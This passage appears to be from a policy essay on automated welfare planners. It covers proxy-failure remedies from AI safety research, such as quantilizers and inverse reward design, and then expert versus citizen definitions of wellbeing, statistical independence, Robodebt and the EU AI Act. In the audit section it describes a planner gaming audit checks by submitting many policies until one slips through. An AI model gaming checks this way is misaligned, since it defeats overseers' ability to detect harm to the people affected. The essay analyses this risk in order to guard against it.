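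Taylor found that quantilizers also behave poorly when decisions are repeated. Suppose officials have a one-in-ten chance of closing day centres in any year, and closures do lasting harm only if they happen five years running. If each year's decision were independent, officials would cause that harm about once in 100,000 five-year periods. But if closures always made up the top tenth of scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose them every year. Choosing a whole five-year plan at once would limit the risk to 1 in 10,000, but the government would then need a trusted distribution of five-year plans.

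### Treating the objective as uncertain

A planner could also use several metrics and choose the policy whose worst score is highest. If the metrics were satisfaction, poverty and loneliness, it could not ruin one to improve the others. Somebody would still have to put the metrics on a common scale, and the method would not protect anything that none of them measures. In a language-model test by Liu and colleagues, a planner that used several reward models together improved only slightly on the baseline.

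Liu and colleagues' own method protects against every objective that has a given correlation, r, with the score. For each policy, they calculate how badly it would do under the least favourable of these objectives, then choose the policy that does best on this test. The result resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for leaving the baseline, but with a strength of

√(1 − r²) / r

This is about 0.5 when r is 0.9 and about 3.2 when r is 0.3, so officials who trusted their metric less would get a much more cautious planner. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. For each simulation, they used the value of r that gave the best worst-case result. These values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes.

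Another version assumes that welfare is a weighted sum of known features and finds the weights under which the chosen policy would look worst. Ministers could use these weights to see where a plan is most vulnerable. In tests, this version lost some of its advantage when the true objective included features missing from the list.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated objective as evidence of what its designers want. It assumes that designers choose objectives that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Any other objective that would have led to the same behaviour in those situations is equally plausible, unless the system has another reason to doubt it.

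Suppose ministers chose a satisfaction target at a time when satisfied pensioners usually had company. The target would have made sense whether they cared only about satisfaction or about company as well, so the planner gives each possibility a probability of one half. A campaign to lower expectations is worth 6 points if only satisfaction matters and −3 if company matters too, while lunch clubs are worth 1 point either way. The campaign is worth 1.5 points on average, so a planner that maximised the average would choose it, while one that maximised the worst-case value would choose the lunch clubs.

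Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot whose designer rewarded it for reaching a target and staying off grass, but forgot about lava. A robot that followed the objective literally could drive through lava. With inverse reward design and worst-case planning, the robot treated the objective as unreliable about lava and went round it. In another version, two sensors had always agreed in training, but now one identified lava as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

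Both robots did worse when the designer's objective relied on software that had already classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The software misled the literal robot because it was fairly likely to label at least one patch of lava as a target, much as the form in Arkansas recorded no foot problems for an amputee. The cautious robot had to use its raw sensor readings to find an objective that matched behaviour planned on the software's labels, and also work out how uncertain that objective was, which made its inference harder. Inverse reward design also works only if the list of possible objectives includes something close to the true one. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are beneficial, such as a pot of gold.

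Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because how risky a policy looks depends on what officials compare it with. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes comparing each state with a baseline. If a government used its current policy as that baseline, existing neglect would count as normal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be essential. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this approach. A planner might ask ministers whether a rise in satisfaction would count as a success if pensioners saw fewer people. One well-chosen question could rule out the campaign without making the planner avoid everything new. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could show when a planner needs more information of this kind. But the planner can ask only about possibilities on its list, and the wording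 of its questions may influence the answers.

### Measures kept for audit

A government can also keep some measures out of the objective and use them only to check the results. For example, it might ask 500 pensioners each year whether they had spent the past week alone. Such a check helps only if somebody acts on the findings, and a survey of this size is imprecise. If 10% say yes, the change from one year to the next has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a rise of 3 points could be due to chance.

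Audit measures become less reliable once people know about them. A manager who knows that auditors will ask people how much company they have can arrange a visit in the week of the survey. The planner can also exploit an audit without seeing the questions, by submitting many policies. If each policy that leaves people lonelier has a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck, a planner that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the planner also learns from ministers' decisions on its proposals, the audit measure gradually becomes part of its objective.

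A government could publish a long list of possible questions, instead of keeping them secret, and choose a few at random each year after the policies have taken effect. Officials could still prepare for the whole list, but that would be harder than preparing for one question. If the list were broad enough, preparing for it might even do some good.

### Noticing that the proxy has failed

Neth doubts that any of the remedies he considers fully solves the problem. One of them is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in their model, a planner can reach the best possible outcome if its proxy always includes the features where extra resources would do the most and the least good, and if everything else stays constant. The planner then moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. Neth replies that finding those features requires measuring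 every feature and its effect on true welfare. A government that could do this would hardly need a proxy. Governments would also have trouble holding constant the things they could not measure.

Neth is more sympathetic to what he calls "chill optimization", in which the government maximises its best available proxy until welfare starts to fall, then stops and looks for a better one. The government only needs to know whether welfare is rising or falling, not by how much. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, though he notes that governments may have legal or institutional reasons to continue with a failing proxy.

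The main difficulty is noticing a fall in welfare early enough, because the metric may not show it and the effects of a policy may take years to appear. If the effects took three years and the planner changed its policies annually, it would have introduced three more sets of changes by the time the effects of the first appeared. Even then, a recession or a natural disaster might have caused the fall, and stopping a good policy would make matters worse. A government could learn more by introducing policies in different towns at different times and comparing the results, but this would slow progress.

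### Which failures the limits address

The table compares how the limits deal with three ways in which a planner can fail.

| Limit | Something the metric omits | A policy nobody has tried | Lowered expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | Protects it if someone listed it | Depends on accurate predictions | Helps if floors measure living conditions |
| Early stopping | Helps if θ is large enough | Depends on accurate predictions | Helps if θ is large enough |
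| Staying close to a baseline | Limits the harm | Discourages it | Helps if such policies are rare now |
| Quantilizing | Limits the harm | Excludes it if officials would never propose it | Helps if officials rarely propose this |
| Several metrics | Helps if one metric covers it | Depends on accurate predictions | Helps if one metric covers living conditions |
| Inverse reward design | Helps if it is on the list of possibilities | Makes the planner cautious | Helps if ministers might have meant more than satisfaction |
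| Audit measures | May reveal the loss | May reveal harm afterwards | May reveal it if auditors check living conditions |

These limits do little to stop citizens and officials from gaming the metrics. A false record of a visit can meet a minimum standard on loneliness just as a real visit can, so governments would also need scoring rules that are hard to manipulate.

Technical limits also don't ensure that "wellbeing" keeps its meaning, and officials may eventually use it to mean a high score. A floor that guarantees every pensioner a weekly visit would still protect the lonely man who scores 9 in year 30, whatever officials then meant by the word. But if those officials thought he was doing well, they might see no reason to keep the floor and could abolish it. Inverse reward design distinguishes the target from what ministers meant by it, but the ministers of year 30 might tell the planner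 that they meant the score.

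## Who sets the target and who can overrule the planner

The lonely pensioner would be safer if ministers could not decide alone whether to keep the floor that protects him. A court, a parliament, a statistical office or the pensioners themselves could also have a say. How much say each should have depends partly on an older dispute about whether experts or citizens should define wellbeing.

### The case for expert planning

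Fabian and colleagues call the experts' side of this dispute the social planner perspective, because its supporters reason as if they stood outside society, like economists' imaginary planner. Fabian and colleagues don't want this to be the normal way of making wellbeing policy, but they grant it several strengths. It counts everybody's welfare, and it makes officials check whether policies work. For example, many people believed that "scared straight" programmes, which tried to frighten young offenders out of crime, were effective until a randomised trial found that they had the opposite effect. Published costs and benefits also help voters judge a government, and make it harder to justify expensive projects that do little good. People also elect politicians so that they don't have to study every decision themselves.

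In *A Happy Choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019) make the technocratic case more modestly than their critics suggest. They want the civil service to use life satisfaction as its measure only "until a better one comes along" (quoted by Fabian and colleagues), and they list its faults: people can lie, questionnaire design can shift the answers, small samples give erratic results, and income seems to matter too little given how hard people work for it. In its favour, the question is cheap to ask, only about 1% of people in large British and German surveys leave it blank, and it lets people judge their own lives.

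Frijters and colleagues cite the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as a precedent. British health officials adopted it decades ago in a crude form, and critics gradually improved it. Parts of the health service still don't use it, but new treatments now have to be shown to be worthwhile. Frijters and colleagues conclude that an imperfect measure can be useful as long as it captures a large part of what it is meant to measure.

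They also have an answer to the experiment in which some people chose an option they didn't expect to make them happier. In 16 of 17 choices, no more than a quarter of people did so. Among students, predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life, such as control and purpose, raised this only to 41%. This is good evidence that happiness covers most of what people want in ordinary choices, but it is less reassuring about a planner, which might find policies that sacrifice far more control or purpose than any option the students saw.

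Frijters and colleagues want councils and employers to experiment, and a central body to record what raised wellbeing, rather than have London run everything. Their model is the British Empire's botanical gardens, which gave farmers new plants to try while Kew Gardens collected the results and passed them on.

The same policy can appear to help or to harm in different studies. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, describes two studies of a 1972 British reform that made pupils stay at school for an extra year. One found that it raised their life satisfaction and the other that it lowered it. Frijters and colleagues put the negative estimate in their table of key findings. A planner relying on that table would have a reason to let children leave school earlier, but relying on the other study would give it a reason to keep them there.

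### The case for involving citizens

An economist has no special authority on what makes a pensioner's life good, though the economist may know much more about regression. Fabian and colleagues' main political objection is that experts have to settle this question before they can measure anything, then present the result as a technical finding. Their ethical objection is that maximisers value freedom only because it makes people happy. If people were equally satisfied without some freedom, a planner would record no loss from taking it away.

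Fabian and colleagues also doubt that the evidence is as solid as planners assume. Americans and Danes report different levels of satisfaction with their finances, but the difference disappears when researchers adjust the answers for how each group rates the same invented people. People also react to being studied. One study used differences in the weather to show that happier call-centre workers are more productive. If managers responded with a wellbeing scheme, staff might see it as a trick to get more work out of them and become less happy and less productive.

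Public services depend on one another. A visit to the doctor improves someone's life more if there is a hospital bed when they need one and the pharmacy has the right drug. A planner can't give doctors' visits a single figure for satisfaction per pound, because the figure changes with the rest of the system.

Fabian and colleagues' alternative is the citizen's perspective, in which the people a policy affects help define wellbeing, different places may use different measures, and everyone agrees on a fair process before anyone chooses a number. Consultation isn't enough. When the Office for National Statistics asked the public in 2010 and 2011 what mattered to them, it relied mostly on tick-box answers and almost entirely overlooked free-text ones. Fabian and colleagues prefer coproduction, in which citizens, the staff who deliver a service and academics share the decisions. Indigenous groups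 who worked with researchers in this way emphasised the quality of recent fishing at local water holes, which no national survey would have asked about.

However, residents can use local control selfishly. Well-organised residents often block new housing, and the people who would have lived in it are not there to object. Fabian and colleagues accept this, but reply that residents would be only one of the groups involved and that discussion often changes their minds. Their reply is more convincing when everyone affected can attend.

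### Measuring thriving with a charity

Alexandrova and Fabian tried coproduction with Turn2us, a British charity that gives grants to people in financial trouble and helps them claim benefits. The charity wanted to know what "thriving" meant for these people and whether its work was helping them thrive.

More than 1,500 of the charity's users answered an opening survey. A working group of four people who had lived through financial hardship, five of the charity's staff and three academics then interviewed one another. The academics looked for common themes, which the group debated and rearranged. About ten more people with experience of hardship criticised the draft at a workshop, and the charity sent the finished report to its users for comment. Participants with experience of hardship received the London living wage, which was £11 an hour at the time.

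The group described thriving as a tree. The roots and soil are what people need first, such as money for rent and bills, good health, and freedom from racism and domestic violence. The trunk and branches stand for finding out what sort of life suits you. One man, a former sales executive, discovered while staying in a homeless shelter that he loved painting. The leaves and flowers are the signs that someone is thriving, including close relationships, control over their life, a sense of purpose and being at peace with themselves. Participants said very little about pleasure or life satisfaction. One woman said she would have called herself satisfied while living with an abusive husband.

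Turn2us had already found that satisfaction questions weren't sensitive enough to detect the effects of its help, and that long questionnaires put off people who needed money urgently. The group therefore produced a theory of thriving and some possible questions, but no fully tested scale. One promising question was whether people had the time, space and resources to plan for the future.

However, nobody could easily compare the results with anything else. Suppose a grant scheme raises the share of people who can plan ahead from 30% to 50%, while a job scheme raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for a year. The Treasury can use the WELLBY to value the job scheme, but it has no price for planning ahead. A planner could use the charity's question to choose between two ways of paying grants, but not to decide whether grants or jobs should get more money.

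Supporters of coproduction answer that measures from different places often share items, such as health, income and respect, which statisticians could standardise. Neighbouring charities could agree on a common measure, then regions, and eventually the whole country. But each time measures were merged, they would lose some of the local detail that was the reason for asking people.

The exercise is also only modest evidence that coproduction is representative. Only 17 people answered the closing survey, though most of them approved of the report. The organisers chose participants who had spare time and worked well in groups, and everyone involved wanted the charity to succeed. Coproducing a need score would be harder with 40 people competing for the same flat.

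### When to plan and when to ask

Fabian and colleagues suggest three considerations for choosing between the perspectives. The first is whether people's interests conflict. A new tram line may help thousands of commuters and keep a few hundred households awake. Adding up satisfaction scores doesn't give those households a reason to accept the noise, so they should have a chance to argue their case. The second is whether a decision matters enough to justify a slow and costly process. Ireland thought abortion did, and held a citizens' assembly before repealing its constitutional ban. The third is scale. Participation is easier in a town than in a country, while national statistics and defence are better suited to central planners.

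An automated planner would make it harder to judge whether a decision matters enough to justify an assembly. A single 3% cut to the budget for day centres hardly would, but a planner that cut the budget by 3% every year for 30 years would leave only 40% of the original money. A government could deal with this by requiring a public debate whenever a service had lost, say, a tenth of its funding since the last debate, however small the individual cuts.

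### Objections to a planner that works

Coproduction may lead to a better target, but some objections apply even when the target is good and the planner works exactly as its designers intended. Mökander and Schroeder raise three such objections to a system they imagine, which revises taxes to reduce inequality in a country whose people have agreed on that goal.

One argument is that pursuing a single value crowds out others. Most people care about both liberty and equality, and sometimes have to give up some of one for the other. A system that scores only equality would never let people keep money just because they were entitled to spend it as they liked.

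Mökander and Schroeder also think that such a system would override people's sense of what they owe one another. Someone may pay tax partly because she thinks she should help her neighbours. The system would measure how she reacts to different rates and tax her as much as its target required, treating her as a source of revenue.

Finally, they object that the system would undermine the idea that people determine their own lives, because it would constantly experiment on people and use what it learned to shape their preferences.

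The objection about competing values is weaker if the government adds constraints to protect liberty, although somebody has to think of them. The objection about obligations could work in the planner's favour. Mökander and Schroeder cite research that people trust institutions more in Sweden, where tax rules are clear and the same for everyone, than in the United States, where many suspect that others get better deals through exemptions. An optimiser that removed exemptions might therefore strengthen people's sense of obligation, though it might weaken it if it changed the rates every month. The objection about self-determination is the hardest to answer, but it also applies to ordinary governments that tax cigarettes to make people smoke less. A planner would do this more continuously and with far more information about each person.

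Mökander and Schroeder warn that making the system fairer, more transparent and more accountable could make these problems worse, because officials would have to calculate and control even more. They add that inconsistent enforcement has always softened the law, as when a clerk accepts a form that arrives a day late. If a government applied all its rules exactly, people might find they disliked the rules.

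They weigh all this against the benefit of having an explicit goal. Few people could follow an optimiser's calculations, but anyone can argue about whether a tax system should aim at equal incomes or equal opportunities. Thoma's complaint that single metrics hide their authors' moral choices would have less force if citizens had debated those choices beforehand.

Having to specify every trade-off can also prevent agreement. Suppose one party supports a bus route to cut pollution and another supports it to help pensioners visit their friends. Both can vote for the route without agreeing on how much clean air is worth compared with company. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. If a planner required the parties to agree on that relative value before it could recommend the route, their arguments might delay the buses for years.

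### Securing the conditions for happiness

In *The use of happiness research for public policy*, Frey and Stutzer (2011) reject the idea that governments should maximise happiness. They want governments to secure good conditions in which people can pursue happiness, faith or freedom in their own way. Citizens would first agree on basic rules while uncertain how those rules would affect them personally, and ordinary politics would then take place within the rules. Frey and Stutzer call this the constitutional approach, although the rules include ordinary laws and customs as well as written constitutions.

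Frey and Stutzer use the example of compensation for car accidents. Some victims get used to an injury quickly and others never do. A court that considered only happiness might pay less to those who adapt quickly, which would give victims a reason to claim they were adapting slowly. Frey and Stutzer point out that maximising happiness can't settle whether adaptation should count, because officials have to decide that before they calculate total happiness. People are more likely to agree on a fair rule before anyone has had an accident, when nobody knows what kind of victim they would be.

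Happiness research can still help people choose the rules. Frey and Stutzer found that people in Swiss cantons with stronger rights to call and vote in referendums were more satisfied with their lives, even after accounting for many other influences. Foreign residents, who live under the same policies but can't vote, benefited less from these stronger rights. This suggests that having a say is worth something in itself, although cantons may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

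Stutzer cites stronger evidence from an experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken in 49 Indonesian villages. Olken randomly assigned villages to choose development projects either through representatives or by a vote of all the villagers. Both methods led to similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice and expected to benefit more from it. A planner could therefore choose the same project the villagers would have chosen and still leave them less satisfied. Stutzer complains that maximisers turn citizens into "metric stations", which report how they feel and have no other part in politics.

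Most people think they are entitled to vote even when elections make them unhappy. A planner that maximises satisfaction might hold more votes because voting raises satisfaction, but it would have a reason to cancel them as soon as they stopped having that effect.

People deciding under uncertainty might also choose to have a planner. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that people who had an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose to maximise average welfare. Frijters and colleagues take a similar view. They say citizens should broadly agree that government exists for their combined wellbeing, and that it can then maximise whichever measure it has provisionally adopted. Frey and Stutzer's best reply is the practical one that, even if citizens agreed to this, the government would have a reason to manipulate the measure.

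### Who controls the statistics

Frey and Stutzer suggest that an institution independent of the government could measure wellbeing, much as independent central banks set interest rates. They note that in the 1980s Britain kept changing how it counted the unemployed, and that all but one of the changes lowered the figure. They admit that nobody has tested how well their proposal would work.

A more recent American case shows how fragile such independence can be. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The same day, President Donald Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, less than halfway through her four-year term. He said the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. Revisions are routine because some employers send in their data late, and commissioners don't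 compile the figures themselves.

The bureau's staff and published methods made it hard to invent a number, but they couldn't protect the commissioner from dismissal. Even if nobody alters any data, a dismissal like this may make the next commissioner hesitate before publishing bad news, and the public may distrust good news that is true. If the official who measured life satisfaction could lose her job whenever it fell, the planner would learn from figures produced under the same pressure. A stronger rule would let a government dismiss her only for misconduct, and only with parliament's consent.

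Independent statistics can still be inaccurate. Britain's Office for National Statistics operates independently of ministers, but in October 2023 it suspended its usual employment estimates because fewer than a fifth of the households in its labour force survey were responding.

Organisations outside government can provide another check. Carnegie UK, a foundation, publishes an index of what it calls collective wellbeing, which has social, economic, environmental and democratic parts, the last covering whether people have a voice in decisions that affect them. Carnegie UK's *UK wellbeing falls as living standards decline and discrimination rises* (2026) reported in October that the country's collective wellbeing had fallen over the past year and that democratic wellbeing had not improved. Ministers cannot fire the foundation's researchers, so a government whose own figures showed steady progress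 would have to explain the difference. But the public did not elect these researchers either, and they also choose what to count.

### Appeals and explanations

Someone whose benefit has been stopped needs a way to challenge that decision, even if the statistics are reliable for the population as a whole. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows why appeals alone may not be enough. The government took the yearly income people had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone had earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits while unemployed in the second, the government assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and treated some of her benefits as a debt.

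Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled several times that the method could not prove a debt. Each successful appeal corrected one person's debt, but nothing obliged the government to change the method for everyone else. The government did not challenge Carney's rulings in a higher court, and it kept using the method. It eventually claimed at least A$1.7 billion unlawfully from about 433,000 people.

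A planner would add to this problem by changing its rules quickly. If it revised a need score every week and an appeal took six months, the tribunal would be judging a formula that was 26 versions out of date. The agency would have to keep every version and the data each one used. It should also have to recheck similar cases whenever a tribunal found a fault in the formula, because the people with the greatest needs are often the least able to appeal.

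Explanations have limits too. Telling a woman that she scored 5 and needed 8 doesn't help her much. If she learns that the agency gave her no points for having nowhere warm to stay, she can show that this is wrong. But she could understand the formula perfectly and still not know why parliament or the planner chose it.

European law gives people some protection against decisions that computers make alone. In December 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rules might therefore still apply to a public agency that has an official approve every need score, if the official almost always follows the score.

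### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The developer must manage foreseeable risks, use suitable data, document how the system works and make it keep records automatically. The developer must also design it so that a person can disregard or reverse its output. The authority using the system must appoint trained people to supervise it, assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it and tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them. Anyone who receives a significant adverse decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the outcome.

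These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities already using such systems by then have until August 2030 to comply. The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025. It could prevent an agency from cutting someone's benefits because of unrelated behaviour, such as how often she used her library card, but would be less likely to stop the agency from using the same information to offer her a support worker.

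The part of the Act that deals with benefits covers decisions about particular people, so much of what a welfare planner does could fall outside it. A system that refuses a pensioner a heating allowance would be high-risk, but one that recommends that ministers abolish the allowance might not be, because it doesn't assess anyone's eligibility. The pensioner would lose the same money either way, but only the refusal would give him a right to an explanation under the Act. Voters are supposed to hold ministers responsible for general policies, but they can do so only if they can find out what the planner recommended and what it was set to maximise.

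*Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing* (TRFT Library & Knowledge Service, 2026) summarises an October report by Carnegie UK, which urges governments across the UK to make collective wellbeing their main framework for governing AI, with particular attention to public services. Under this approach, abolishing the allowance would matter as much as refusing it, since both leave people colder. Because the foundation's idea of wellbeing includes having a voice, officials would also have to ask whether pensioners had any say. The framework would be less useful for deciding what to do if AI raised living standards while reducing people's say in decisions, unless somebody decided which should take priority.

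### Targets that expire

A parliament could make every target lapse after a fixed period unless members voted to renew it. Supporters of an outdated metric would then need a majority to keep it, whereas otherwise its opponents would need one to remove it. The vote would also give everyone a regular occasion to ask whether the metric still reflects people's lives.

An expiry date on the target can also change which policy the planner chooses. In the earlier comparison, spending on living conditions produced a higher total score over five years than a campaign to lower expectations, but a lower one over six. If the planner counted only the years before its target expired, a five-year limit would make it choose living conditions. But the same limit would make it less likely to open nurseries whose main benefits came ten years later. Parliament could reduce this problem by making the planner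 count later benefits that independent experts had checked. The checks would have to cover expectations as well, or the planner would favour the campaign again.

What happens when a target lapses matters as much as the expiry date. If all benefits stopped, parliament would renew even a bad target to avoid chaos. If existing policies continued and the planner only lost its authority to change them, members could vote no without causing that chaos.

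Britain's child poverty targets show the value of protecting the measure separately from the target. In 2010 Parliament passed a law with several targets for 2020, including one to have fewer than 10% of children living in households below 60% of the median income. In 2016 a new government abolished the targets. It also planned to end the legal duty to report on the income measures, but after resistance in the House of Lords it agreed to keep publishing the figures each year, so everyone could still see whether ministers would have met the targets.

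### Voting on the weights

If a planner combines several measures, the people who set the weights have a large influence on the policies it chooses. Suppose its score covers only warmth and company. Policy A raises warmth by 4 points and lowers company by 1, while Policy B raises both by 1. If w is the weight on company and the rest goes to warmth, the scores are:

A = 4(1 − w) − w = 4 − 5w

B = (1 − w) + w = 1

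A wins whenever w, the weight on company, is below 0.6. A minister who wants A can get it by persuading officials that a 50% weight sounds balanced, without having to defend making people lonelier.

Legislators could prevent this by approving the weights themselves, ideally before they saw which policies each set would favour. That would put them closer to the uncertainty that Frey and Stutzer think makes people fair. The planner should then publish the weight at which its recommendation would change, so that everyone could see that it recommended A only if company got less than 60%. If most members had found 50% and 65% equally reasonable, they would know that their vote on the weights had not really settled which policy to choose.

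Majority voting may not produce a clear winner, however. Suppose three parties of equal size are choosing between three sets of weights.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Party 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Party 3 | Z | X | Y |

Two parties prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If parliament votes on X and Y first and then puts the winner against Z, it will choose Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it will choose X. Whoever decides the order of the votes could therefore decide the weights. Koster and colleagues' Democratic AI did not need agreed weights, because it learned to win votes directly.

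Parliament also can't foresee everything that a planner will do with the weights it approves. Fabian and colleagues mention a proposal to let panels of ordinary citizens review decisions afterwards or use a suspensive veto, which delays a policy without killing it. A panel that included pensioners could hold up the closure of a day centre for six months, and ministers would then have to defend the closure in public and vote again. Waiting would do little harm, because the region could still close the centre later. But people could die during a delay if the planner had proposed opening emergency shelters in a cold spell, so the panel's power would have to depend on how easily someone could reverse the policy and what might happen to people in the meantime.
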